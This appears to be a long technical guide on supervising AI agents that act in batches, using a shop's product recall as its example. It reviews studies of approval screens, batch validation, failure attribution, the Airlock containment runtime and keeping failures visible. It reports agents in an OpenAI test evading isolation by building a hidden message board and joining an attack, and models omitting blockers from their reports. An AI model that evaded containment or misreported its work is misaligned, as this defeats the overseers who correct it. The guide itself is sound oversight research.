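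People who set rules may have approved more because they felt that the system was already protecting them, but the experiment can't test that explanation. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so the shop shouldn't judge an approval screen by how safe its employees say they feel.

The automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. An automatic reviewer may therefore lose much of its value if its only response to a problem is to refer it to someone who is inclined to approve.

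Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake. An action outside the task also isn't necessarily harmful. For example, 88% of the group that approved everything let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger without them, at 25.0 points.

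The four categories were broad, which may have encouraged people to choose "ask". For example, a rule against all spending would have blocked a taxi that the user had requested. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for reading private data, even though the user had requested neither of the actions in that category.

A rule is useful to the shop only if it settles the decision in advance, like "never refund more than the customer paid." A rule like "ask about refunds" would bring back the 20 refund prompts.

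### Reviewing a long record of finished work

A reviewer who sees the whole batch at the end has more information but also more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

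In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

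The second study compared shorter summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Approving plans carries a similar risk, because a sensible plan can make a reviewer less suspicious of how the agent carried it out.

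For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked each checklist item to the evidence behind it. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the linked checklist and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was higher with the linked checklist, at 4.8 compared with 3.6.

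The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. The shop should base its ticks on a separate check of the orders and never on the agent's own report. It should also list the agent's assumptions, such as whether a refund includes the delivery charge.

### Does it matter how many actions a reviewer sees at once?

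There is very little direct evidence on batch size. Most experiments change the form of the decision but not its size. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four screens that gave different amounts of context. The simplest was a conventional prompt, and the fullest linked the request to earlier actions and showed their combined consequences. The study did not vary how many actions ran between reviews.

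In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps between checks. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent through tasks of 8, 12 or 16 steps. Each person sometimes checked only at the end and sometimes at intermediate points. A program chose those points by weighing the time needed for a check against the expected time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. This method is similar to the batch-size formula for the shop, but it counts only the reviewer's time.

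Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Each check took 38% less time because the person had fewer steps to think about, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred checking this way. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

So Zhou and colleagues support checking before the end, at least for an agent that often makes mistakes. Their simulated agent was wrong in six of every seven trials, and a more reliable one would justify fewer checks. They also compared only two schedules and measured time, not harm, in tasks where the agent could redo its mistakes. None of these studies tested whether reviewers stop more wrong refunds when they review 20 together than when they review them one by one.

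### Validating the effects of a whole task

Cordon, the runtime built by Chen and colleagues, lets software examine the whole batch before anything becomes final. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and the runtime holds outside actions in a queue, as Atomix does with emails. Cordon also records which earlier results each change or message drew on. It then checks the batch as a whole against what the user wants, what the agent may do, and the operator's policies.

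Chen and colleagues write the condition for releasing a task *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

A task may commit only if it satisfies the constraints *Cₜ* in force at that moment, all its external effects *E* are still pending, and the runtime can still reverse its local writes *W* and deletions *D*. The constraints are indexed by time because the user may have changed their mind or withdrawn a permission since the agent started.

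In one test case, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to work, so a sandbox would have let it continue. Cordon counted the files the command would delete, found more than the policy allowed, and discarded the pending deletions. A similar count might have stopped the script that erased 48,218 files, if the runtime had first run the script on a copy.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a hidden risk, such as leaking a secret or changing a sensitive setting. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effects became final.

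This result is weaker than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves around five kinds of risk that closely match Cordon's rules. They also imitated the other defences instead of running the original products. The result does show that information about the whole task can reveal harm that isn't visible in single calls, but it provides little evidence about risks that nobody has written a rule for.

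Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary work. On part of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a set of command-line tasks, the agent succeeded every time with or without Cordon. In the risky workflows, the average run took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with every request approved. It took 23.6 seconds with risky requests rejected, because those runs ended early. The approvals followed preset policies, so the tests don't show how well a person would judge Cordon's requests.

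Cordon would hold the shop's refunds and emails, and its records could show that all of them depended on one product code. But it would release the two wrong refunds unless the shop had given it a rule for checking each order against the recall notice. It also can't undo or hold back the effects of tools that bypass it.

### Reviewing the 20 orders once

The evidence favours fewer human decisions, each with more information, after software has checked whatever it can. None of the studies tested a complete procedure of this kind, but a reasonable one for the recall would be:

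1. Let the agent make the changes that the shop can fully undo.
2. Hold the refunds and emails.
3. Have a program check the whole batch.
4. Show the result to one person, with similar orders grouped together and the exceptions first.
5. Let that person approve some orders and reject others.
6. Tie the approval to the exact content, and check again just before release.

The agent first marks the 20 order records as cancelled, while the shop reserves the stock so that it can restore the orders. For small reversible changes, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel an action before it runs. The agent could add notes to orders this way without waiting for an answer.

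The program then compares each order with the recall notice. An employee has to type the product code from the notice, because a code supplied by the agent would repeat its mistake. The program should also search all the shop's orders for the recalled product. If the agent misread the code, it may have left out orders that belong in the recall, and no approval prompt would appear for a call the agent never made.

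Suppose the program finds that 18 orders match and two contain a different product. The reviewer would first see those two orders, along with any that the agent missed. The other 18 would appear as one group, with the number of refunds, the total amount, one copy of the email template and a list of recipients. If the template has the wrong refund amount, the reviewer needs to notice it only once. The reviewer should also open two or three orders from the group, since the program can find only the errors it checks for.

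The shop should decide in advance what counts as an exception. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured how well reviewers agreed on the risk of 125 agent actions and found only moderate agreement, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also treats human attention as limited, so every unnecessary question about a routine refund leaves less attention for important questions. A fixed rule, such as flagging any refund that differs from the price paid, avoids some of this disagreement.

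The reviewer should approve or reject each order as a whole, rather than each call separately. If the reviewer could approve an email but reject its refund, the customer would again be promised a refund that the shop hadn't issued. When the reviewer removes the two wrong orders, the runtime should drop their refunds and emails and restore their records. It can process the other 18 orders, issuing each refund before sending its email.

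The reviewer also needs a way to reject the agent's whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting an approach from rejecting a single action. Two orders with the wrong product might be isolated slips, or the agent might have searched for the wrong code from the start. In the second case, removing the two orders would leave the cause in place, and the agent could repeat the mistake in the next batch.

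An action's content must not change after a reviewer approves it. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* recommends computing a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the content changes, from the exact action. The approval contains this digest and the reviewer's identity, expires after 15 minutes, and works only once. Just before acting, the software confirms that the digest still matches and that the facts behind the decision still hold.

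The lecture asks students to consider a tool that is about to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after approval. A single digest for the whole list would make all 120 approvals invalid. A shop can avoid the same problem by giving each order its own digest, so that if a customer changes order 9, only that order goes back to the reviewer. The email template would also need a digest, because changing it affects every customer.

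If the reviewer is away, the runtime should keep holding the batch and not treat silence as approval. But customers may be using a dangerous product in the meantime, so the shop should name a second reviewer before the recall begins.

The shop can also test whether the review works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also suggests planting proposals that contain an error and blocking them before they take effect. The shop could occasionally add an invented order for a product that isn't part of the recall. If the reviewer approves it, the runtime discards it and the shop learns that the screen or the workload needs to change. A long run of approvals doesn't show that the review works, because people may keep approving out of fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

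## Finding the action that caused a failure and stopping its effects

Even a careful review lets some errors through. When a customer complains about a refund from the recall, the shop has to work out which of the 60 calls went wrong and stop any work that still relies on the mistake.

### Why batches hide causes

If a check fails after 60 calls, any of them could be the cause, whereas if the shop had checked each call as the agent made it, the failure would point to the latest one. Suppose the stock count is three units too high after the recall. All 20 record changes altered that count, and none returned an error. The results may have come back together, listed in the order of the requests rather than the order the calls took effect. If the runtime cancelled some calls after a failure, their error messages can also draw attention to calls that never ran.

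*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps inherit an earlier mistake and can show stronger signs of failure than the step that made it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieves a correct table at step 12. Another overlooks the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the wrong total appears only at step 19. In the recall, the misread product code would look like an ordinary lookup, and the refund for a safe product would look like the error.

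### Searching by halving

Suppose that exactly one of the 60 calls caused the failure, and that the shop can replay the calls on test copies of its database, payment service and email server. It restores the starting state, replays the first 30 calls and checks whether the failure appears. If it does, one of those 30 calls caused it; otherwise, one of the other 30 did. Each further test halves the number of possible causes, so the shop needs at most six tests to go from 60 calls to 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. For *n* calls, the maximum number of tests is log₂ *n*, rounded up.

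The number of tests needed to find the call that caused a failure grows slowly with batch size. A batch of three calls needs up to two tests, and a batch of 60 needs up to six. This method requires replaying the calls, which is often impossible for an agent's most damaging actions.

Halving also assumes that a single action caused the failure. Suppose an agent makes eight calls to tidy up the shop's files. The third deletes the price list and the sixth deletes its only backup. The backup survives if the shop replays only calls 1 to 4, and the price list survives if it replays only calls 5 to 8. Neither half reproduces the failure, so the shop can't tell which half to search next.

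The shop could instead start every replay at the beginning of the batch, running the first four calls, then the first six, then the first five. Each call then runs after all the calls that originally preceded it. The replays show that the price list is lost at call 6, but they identify only the call that completed the damage.

### What delta debugging adds

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated a search that can find such combinations. Their *delta debugging* algorithm starts with a set of changes that is known to cause a failure and works as follows:

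1. Split the set into two groups and test each group alone.
2. If a group causes the failure, discard everything else and start again with that group.
3. If no group does, test what remains when each group in turn is left out. If the failure still appears, discard the group that was left out and continue.
4. If neither kind of test causes the failure, split the set into twice as many groups. Stop when every group contains a single change and nothing more can go.

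For the eight file calls, this takes 16 different tests and leaves calls 3 and 6. The extra generality requires more tests, since finding a single culprit among eight would take three.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one of the remaining changes makes the failure disappear. Removing several at once might still leave a smaller set that fails. To guarantee the smallest possible set, the shop might have to test every combination of its 60 calls, about 10¹⁸ in all.

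Zeller and Hildebrandt tried the method on the Mozilla web browser, which had crashed after 95 user actions. Their program reduced these to the three needed to cause the crash, and 896 lines of a web page to the one line that caused it. This took 139 automated tests and 35 minutes on a PC of the time.

They also developed a variant that compares a failing case with a working one and narrows down the difference between them. Reducing that one line to its shortest failing form took 26 tests, while the variant took seven to find a single character that determined whether the line failed. A shop that ran a similar recall successfully last month could compare that run with the failed one in the same way.

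Some tests are inconclusive. If the shop replays a refund without the record change it depends on, the refund may stop with an unrelated error. Zeller and Hildebrandt call this "unresolved", and the algorithm then tries other groupings. The shop can avoid many such tests by keeping the three calls for each order together. It then has 20 orders to search instead of 60 calls, and finding a single faulty order takes at most five halvings.

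*VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving coding agents, uses a similar reduction on failed runs. The system starts a fresh copy of the project, repeats only selected commands and file edits, and accepts the shorter run only if the same tests fail as before. Of 235 shortened runs, 230 still contained at least one of the agent's edits. In the other five, the failure appeared without any edit by the agent, so debugging its edits would have wasted time.

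### Runs that don't repeat

The shop can't replay refunds and emails on real customers. It can use test accounts instead, but they may not reproduce the timeout or the unusual customer record that caused the failure.

The model may also choose different calls when it runs again. *Chronicle* (2026) states that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the original sequence. Its solution is to record every result from the model and the tools, then supply those results during the replay. This reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. A developer can also run new code for one component while the rest of the replay uses the recording. For example, the shop could test a new rule for refund amounts against the agent's original requests. But the recording can't show what the model would have done if the new code had returned a different result than the original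 did.

If a failure appears only sometimes, a successful replay doesn't clear the calls in it. Suppose the failure appears in 70% of replays that include the culprit. A single replay has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a faulty half. Three replays per step reduce this to 2.7%, but the six-step search may then need 18 replays.

A restored copy of a saved state can behave differently from the original run, even when the copy seems perfect. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and had a fixed program, not a model, continue from each copy. The copies always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%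 of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

The final result of the task was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the difference. A shop that compares its replays only with each other could make the same mistake. It should first replay the whole batch unchanged and confirm that the original failure recurs.

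### How well models find the cause in a log

If the shop can't replay the batch, it has to find the cause of the failure from the log, which researchers call *failure attribution*. The aim is usually to identify the agent at fault and its *decisive error*, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

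Deng and colleagues have since identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the benchmark's 184 failures and the responsible step in 52.7%. Their method has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and which later steps they affected, and tries to identify the correction that would have saved the task. Part of the progress comes from better models. With them, one of the 2025 methods now finds the right step in up to 37.5% of cases by having a model narrow down the log, repeatedly judging which half contains the error.

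The highest scores come from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which replays a run up to a chosen point and inserts one error, so the correct answer is known. However, the task is easier.

| Failures | Study | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, natural errors | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, natural errors | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors (300 cases) | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
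| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | Jin and colleagues | 91.4% |
| TraceElephant, natural errors | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| TraceElephant, natural errors | Jin and colleagues | 27.0% and 35.7%, for two agent systems |

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both trained their systems on labelled failures. The training sets for natural errors were much smaller, which may explain some of the drop in scores on those errors. But Deng and colleagues used no such training and also did far better on inserted errors. The *RecordRoute* system ranks steps by their words and short strings of characters, without a language model. Its success on inserted errors suggests that they may contain recognisable wording that natural ones lack. The lower scores on natural errors are the better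 guide for the shop, because its agent makes its own mistakes.

Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 natural failures. Before its annotators discussed the cases, their agreement on the step scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some recent work accepts several defensible answers for each failure.

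Which action counts as the cause of a failure also depends on the definition. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the product code, and a second agent that checks the orders misses the error. Under the usual definition, the cause is the misreading, but under TraceElephant's it is the missed check, because the batch was still recoverable until then. The shop should fix both the misreading and the check.

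Errors that raise no alarm are especially hard to trace. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with data, found that models usually searched in the right direction but stopped about one step short of the cause. When data drifted without failing any test, the agents detected the drift but couldn't confirm a single cause. GPT-5-mini gave no answer in 60% of cases but was right in 88% of the cases it did answer. For the recall, a model that reports uncertainty is more useful than one that always names a suspect, because an employee may act on a wrong name.

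Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They recommend restoring the state just before the suspected step, changing only that step or what the agent saw, and letting the run continue. A model can shorten the list of suspected causes, and replaying the run this way can test them.

### What the log must record

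Many logs contain only what the agents produced. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, such a log isn't enough for a developer to find the cause reliably. In their tests on TraceElephant, a model with the complete record found the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it saw neither the agents' inputs nor the description of the system. Removing only the inputs reduced the score to 19%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised the score from 30.3% to 33.3%. In these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task, which a shop often won't have.

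For a batch, each call needs at least five entries:

| Entry | Example for a refund on order 7 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Refund 7, requested by subagent 2 | Match the request to its result and any retries |
| Batch | Recall batch 1, turn 4 | Find the other calls that ran before the same check |
| Inputs read | Order 7 at version 4, list of recalled orders at version 1 | Trace back to the source of an error |
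| Versions written | The payment service's refund reference | Find later work that used the result |
| Approval relied on | The reviewer's name and the digest of the approved order | Determine whether the reviewer approved the error or the agent departed from the approval |

With these entries, an employee can start from the wrong refund and find that it relied on version 1 of the list. The employee can follow the list's entry to the call that read the recall notice and see the misread code there. The employee can then look up every other call that read version 1, including any that saved the wrong code in the agent's notes.

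For an input such as order 7, the log needs to identify the version of the record that the call used, because the record may have changed since. The shop has to keep that version if it wants to replay the call. The log should also include the time of each call, the full result, and an explicit note for any call that never ran. The runtime should write these entries itself and prevent the agent from changing them, since an agent's own account of what it read may be wrong.

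When agents work in parallel, even a complete log is hard to read because steps from different agents are mixed together. *CoLFA* (2026) follows the handoffs between agents and groups related steps. The shop could do the same by sorting its log by order number instead of time.

### Following a bad output through the system

Finding the cause may take hours, during which agents can keep acting on the mistake. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that uses its log to stop the affected work while the rest continues. Airlock chooses what to stop based on where the error has already spread, unlike partitions, which are set up in advance to limit an error's reach.

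Every message, file and outside action passes through software that runs on each computer and records what each agent read and wrote. A central controller combines these records into a *provenance graph*, in which an arrow from one item to another means the first could have influenced the second. Arrows also connect successive turns of a conversation, because an agent may remember what it read earlier.

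When an alert names a faulty output, Airlock marks it as tainted and follows the arrows forward. Let *X*₀ be the set of outputs named in the alert. An item *v* is tainted if

*v* is in *X*₀, or *v* used a tainted item *u* after *u* became tainted.

The timing matters because an agent that read a shared file before the error entered it is not affected. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

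When an alert describes only a symptom, such as a wrong refund, Airlock follows the arrows backward to list a few likely causes. In simulations, the true cause was first on the list in 37% of cases and among the first three in 97%.

### Full quarantine and the minimum cut

Airlock can then contain the error in two ways. *Full quarantine*, the default, pauses every tainted task, blocks its outgoing messages and actions, and holds everything it has already produced. This method needs no calculation beyond following the arrows.

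The *minimum cut* is meant to keep the error from reaching *protected effects*, the outside actions the operator most wants to prevent, with as little disruption as possible. Suppose the agent that handles recall refunds also answers customers' questions about deliveries. Full quarantine pauses the agent, so the questions go unanswered. The minimum cut may instead withdraw only the agent's permission to issue refunds and send emails.

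The controller draws a network of the tasks now running and the actions they could take next. It has a set of switches, each of which removes some connections. For example, one pauses a task and another revokes a permission. Each switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. The controller chooses the set of switches *C* that

minimises the sum of *c*(*a*) over all *a* in *C*, so that no path leads from tainted work to a protected effect.

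A bad estimate of how much disruption a cut would cause may lead to stopping more healthy work than necessary, but it can't make an unsafe cut count as safe. Finding the least disruptive safe cut is computationally hard in general, because one switch may affect several agents, such as those that share a credential. When each switch affects only one point in the network, a standard algorithm solves the problem exactly, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

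A switch is also useless if it acts too late. By default, Airlock allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for a command to take effect, so it doesn't rely on a switch to stop an action due in less than 450 milliseconds. These are estimates, and a command to the busiest computer sometimes took more than two seconds. Airlock therefore places broader holds when time is short. It waits until every computer has confirmed its commands and the controller has received the relevant logs, then releases the holds it doesn't need. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted action can reach a protected effect after that point.

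### A smart home with a bad schedule

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated smart-home service of three agents. A planner supplies a schedule with one corrupted entry. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and sometimes switches a desk lamp on or off. A third agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The late alert comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. By then, the assistant has typically sent seven wrong lamp commands. The table shows counts of what happens after that alert, averaged over five runs.

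| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers to users | Correct commands from the third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's later messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant had already read it and kept the error in its memory. Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands but also stopped the healthy agent's work. Both forms of Airlock stopped the lamp commands without interrupting the healthy agent.

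In this case, though, just stopping the affected team worked exactly as well as full quarantine. The minimum cut kept the assistant available, but all its answers were contaminated. Zhan and colleagues had not classed answers as protected effects. A shop that made the same choice might stop the mistaken refunds while its agent kept telling customers that safe products were dangerous.

When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, blocking the schedule worked best. It kept all 45 answers correct, while each form of Airlock kept an average of nine correct because its commands usually arrived after the first read.

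The minimum cut was more useful in a second test, with real lamps and language models. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar with one corrupted booking. Across 161 runs with six model setups, neither form of Airlock let a wrong lamp command or announcement through after the alert. When the error started with the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant correctly answer all but the one about the corrupted booking. The home-automation system's records confirmed that none of the 704 lamp commands Airlock held reached a lamp.

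### Results from the larger trials

Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on their test system, the 161 smart-home runs, and 24,266 simulations. The table compares Airlock with the controls in LangGraph and in A2A, Google's system for communication between agents. "Healthy work" means unaffected tasks that the response put at risk. The last column counts only work that the agents didn't have to repeat.

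| Response | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | 68 points less than the minimum cut |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
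| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint eventually completed the healthy work, but only by running 111 tasks again and repeating 25 outside actions.

Zhan and colleagues' method kept 82 and 96 percentage points more healthy work than the two LangGraph controls that stopped every faulty action. They summarise the advantage over LangGraph as 68 to 96 points and describe the alternatives as leak-free, but the 68-point figure comes from the comparison with "block and resume", which let faulty actions through in 12 of 18 runs.

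In a separate set of 54 runs, both forms of Airlock again stopped every faulty action after the alert. Stopping the faulty agent's team succeeded in 15 runs, and blocking only the faulty output succeeded in three. Stopping everything downstream of the error succeeded in all 54 but kept only 38% of the healthy work.

The choice between Airlock's two forms, full quarantine and the minimum cut, mattered less. In ordinary workflows, the difference in how much healthy work they kept was small enough to be due to chance, and full quarantine sent fewer than half as many control messages. The minimum cut was clearly better only when the faulty agent kept starting new tasks. In that case, it kept 100% of the healthy work, compared with 54% for full quarantine. A small organization could reasonably use full quarantine alone.

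### What Airlock assumes

Airlock needs a correct alert. In most of the trials, the test program named the true source of the error at a fixed time, so the results show how well Airlock contains a known fault, not how well it detects one. In 36 runs that started from a symptom alone, 27 had no faulty action after the alert. The other nine all had a corrupted plan that fed several branches of the work, and Airlock contained only the branch with the symptom. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit. A misread product code does neither, so the alert would have to come from a check of the orders or from a customer. (Whether an alert reaches anyone is a separate problem.)

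Airlock, like Atomix and Cordon, can only stop actions that pass through the runtime. The controller also has to keep up with the logs. In a stress test with 63 agents, log entries arrived up to two minutes late, and 21 of the 22 runs had at least one faulty action after the alert. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained the error, but it couldn't stop actions whose log entries hadn't arrived.

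Tracing what an agent read also flags more actions than actually went wrong. When three coding agents worked on a document together, three writes based on an outdated version led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 messages as tainted. In the recall, all 20 orders depend on the list with the misread code, so Airlock would hold all the remaining refunds even though 18 of the orders belong in the recall. An employee would have to check the orders and release the correct refunds. Airlock can't reverse refunds that have already gone out or remove the wrong code from an agent's memory.

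Finally, the design assumes that agents don't adapt to evade it. Zhan and colleagues introduce their work with an incident from July 2026 that may not fit this assumption. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI stopped the tests and wiped the repository, but within two days new agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Airlock could have traced those messages only if every use of the repository passed through it, and none of its trials included agents looking for another way to communicate.

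## Keeping contained failures visible to overseers

Airlock can contain an error only after an alert identifies it, and many ways of limiting damage make an alert less likely. A retry turns an error into a success, and a rollback can erase the log along with the damage. The *overseer*, the person or automatic reviewer responsible for noticing and correcting what an agent does, may then see 20 completed orders and conclude that the recall went well.

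### Retries that hide a failing service

Suppose the runtime tries each refund up to three times, and each attempt fails independently with probability *p*. A refund then fails for good with probability *p*³. If the payment service deteriorates and *p* rises from 1% to 20%, on average four of the 20 refunds will fail at the first attempt, but each has only a 0.8% chance of failing for good. There is an 85% chance that all 20 eventually go through, in which case a screen that lists only final results would show no sign of trouble.

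Meanwhile, the runtime sends 1 + *p* + *p*², or 1.24, requests per refund, which is 24% more work for a service that may be failing because it is already overloaded. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that retries mostly make things worse in real distributed systems, because overload often triggers retries, which then add to the load.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains that a service may need few retries for months and then many at once, in conditions its team has never tested. Amazon's teams therefore track the overall retry rate and set an alarm for when retries become frequent. The shop's runtime could also track retries by recording the first result of every refund as well as the last.

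### Fallbacks and circuit breakers

A *fallback* replaces a failed method with a different one. For instance, the shop's runtime might send a gift voucher whenever a card refund fails.

AWS describes a fallback that caused a major outage at Amazon in about 2001. The retail website displayed shipping speeds from a cache, or local copy of the data, on each web server, because the main database couldn't handle so many queries. If a cache failed, its web server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server turned to the database, and the load locked it up. The whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

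Amazon now almost always prefers to make the main method more reliable, or to return the error and let the calling program handle it. Where a fallback is essential, its teams run it as often as possible so that its faults appear during normal operation. The voucher fallback, by contrast, would run only when card refunds were already failing. RAC, the recovery system that Perera and colleagues built, similarly has a language model suggest another tool when a call keeps failing, and the shop may never have used that tool before. At the least, the runtime should label substitutes as such, so that a voucher doesn't count as a refund.

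A *circuit breaker*, which Nygard recommends in *Release It!*, opens after a set number of calls to a service have failed. While it is open, it rejects every call immediately instead of passing it to the service. After a pause it lets a trial call through, and it closes again if that call succeeds. This prevents retries from piling up and gives operators one simple thing to watch. Nygard advises logging every change in the breaker's state and showing it to operators, because an open breaker always means that something is wrong. But if a fallback answers every rejected call, nobody may notice the failure for days.

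### Keeping the log out of reach

If a script deletes the wrong files and the runtime restores an earlier snapshot of the sandbox, the files come back, but any log stored in the sandbox loses its record of the deletion. The restored agent can't report the mistake either.

Some designs discard failures on purpose. Sun and colleagues kept failed attempts out of their data-analysis agent's memory and files, and the agent scored higher as a result. But an overseer needs to see those attempts, so the runtime should save them somewhere the agent doesn't read.

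The log that keeps a restored agent from repeating refunds can also serve the overseer, as long as it is stored outside the agent's saved state and the agent can't change it. A rollback should add an entry to this log and never remove one. *Always-On Agents* lists "rollback traceability" as one of five properties that a long-running agent should preserve.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built partly to keep contained failures visible to overseers. The runtime sends structured records of the agent's actions to the application that contains the agent, and keeps traces that a developer can replay. The paper lists as one threat that nobody can determine which call or decision caused a failure. It offers no formal guarantee of safety, and the records help only if the application displays them to someone.

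### Reports that leave out obstacles

Most people will read an agent's summary before its log, and the summary may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

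According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. So a model's reports can become less complete even when its other behaviour hardly changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". The name suggests intent, but a model could also omit an obstacle because it rated it unimportant, and the shop would be equally uninformed.

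Each additional agent between a failure and the overseer makes it more likely that the overseer never hears of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that planning, executing and evaluating agents can obscure critical information before a person sees any output. If a subagent reports to the main agent, the main agent reports to the shop, and each passes on a failure 80% of the time, the shop hears of only 64% of failures. RAC has this weakness too, since it describes a rollback in the agent's context and relies on the agent to tell anyone else. Sending a report directly from the runtime to the shop avoids the problem.

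### Why teams of agents overlook problems

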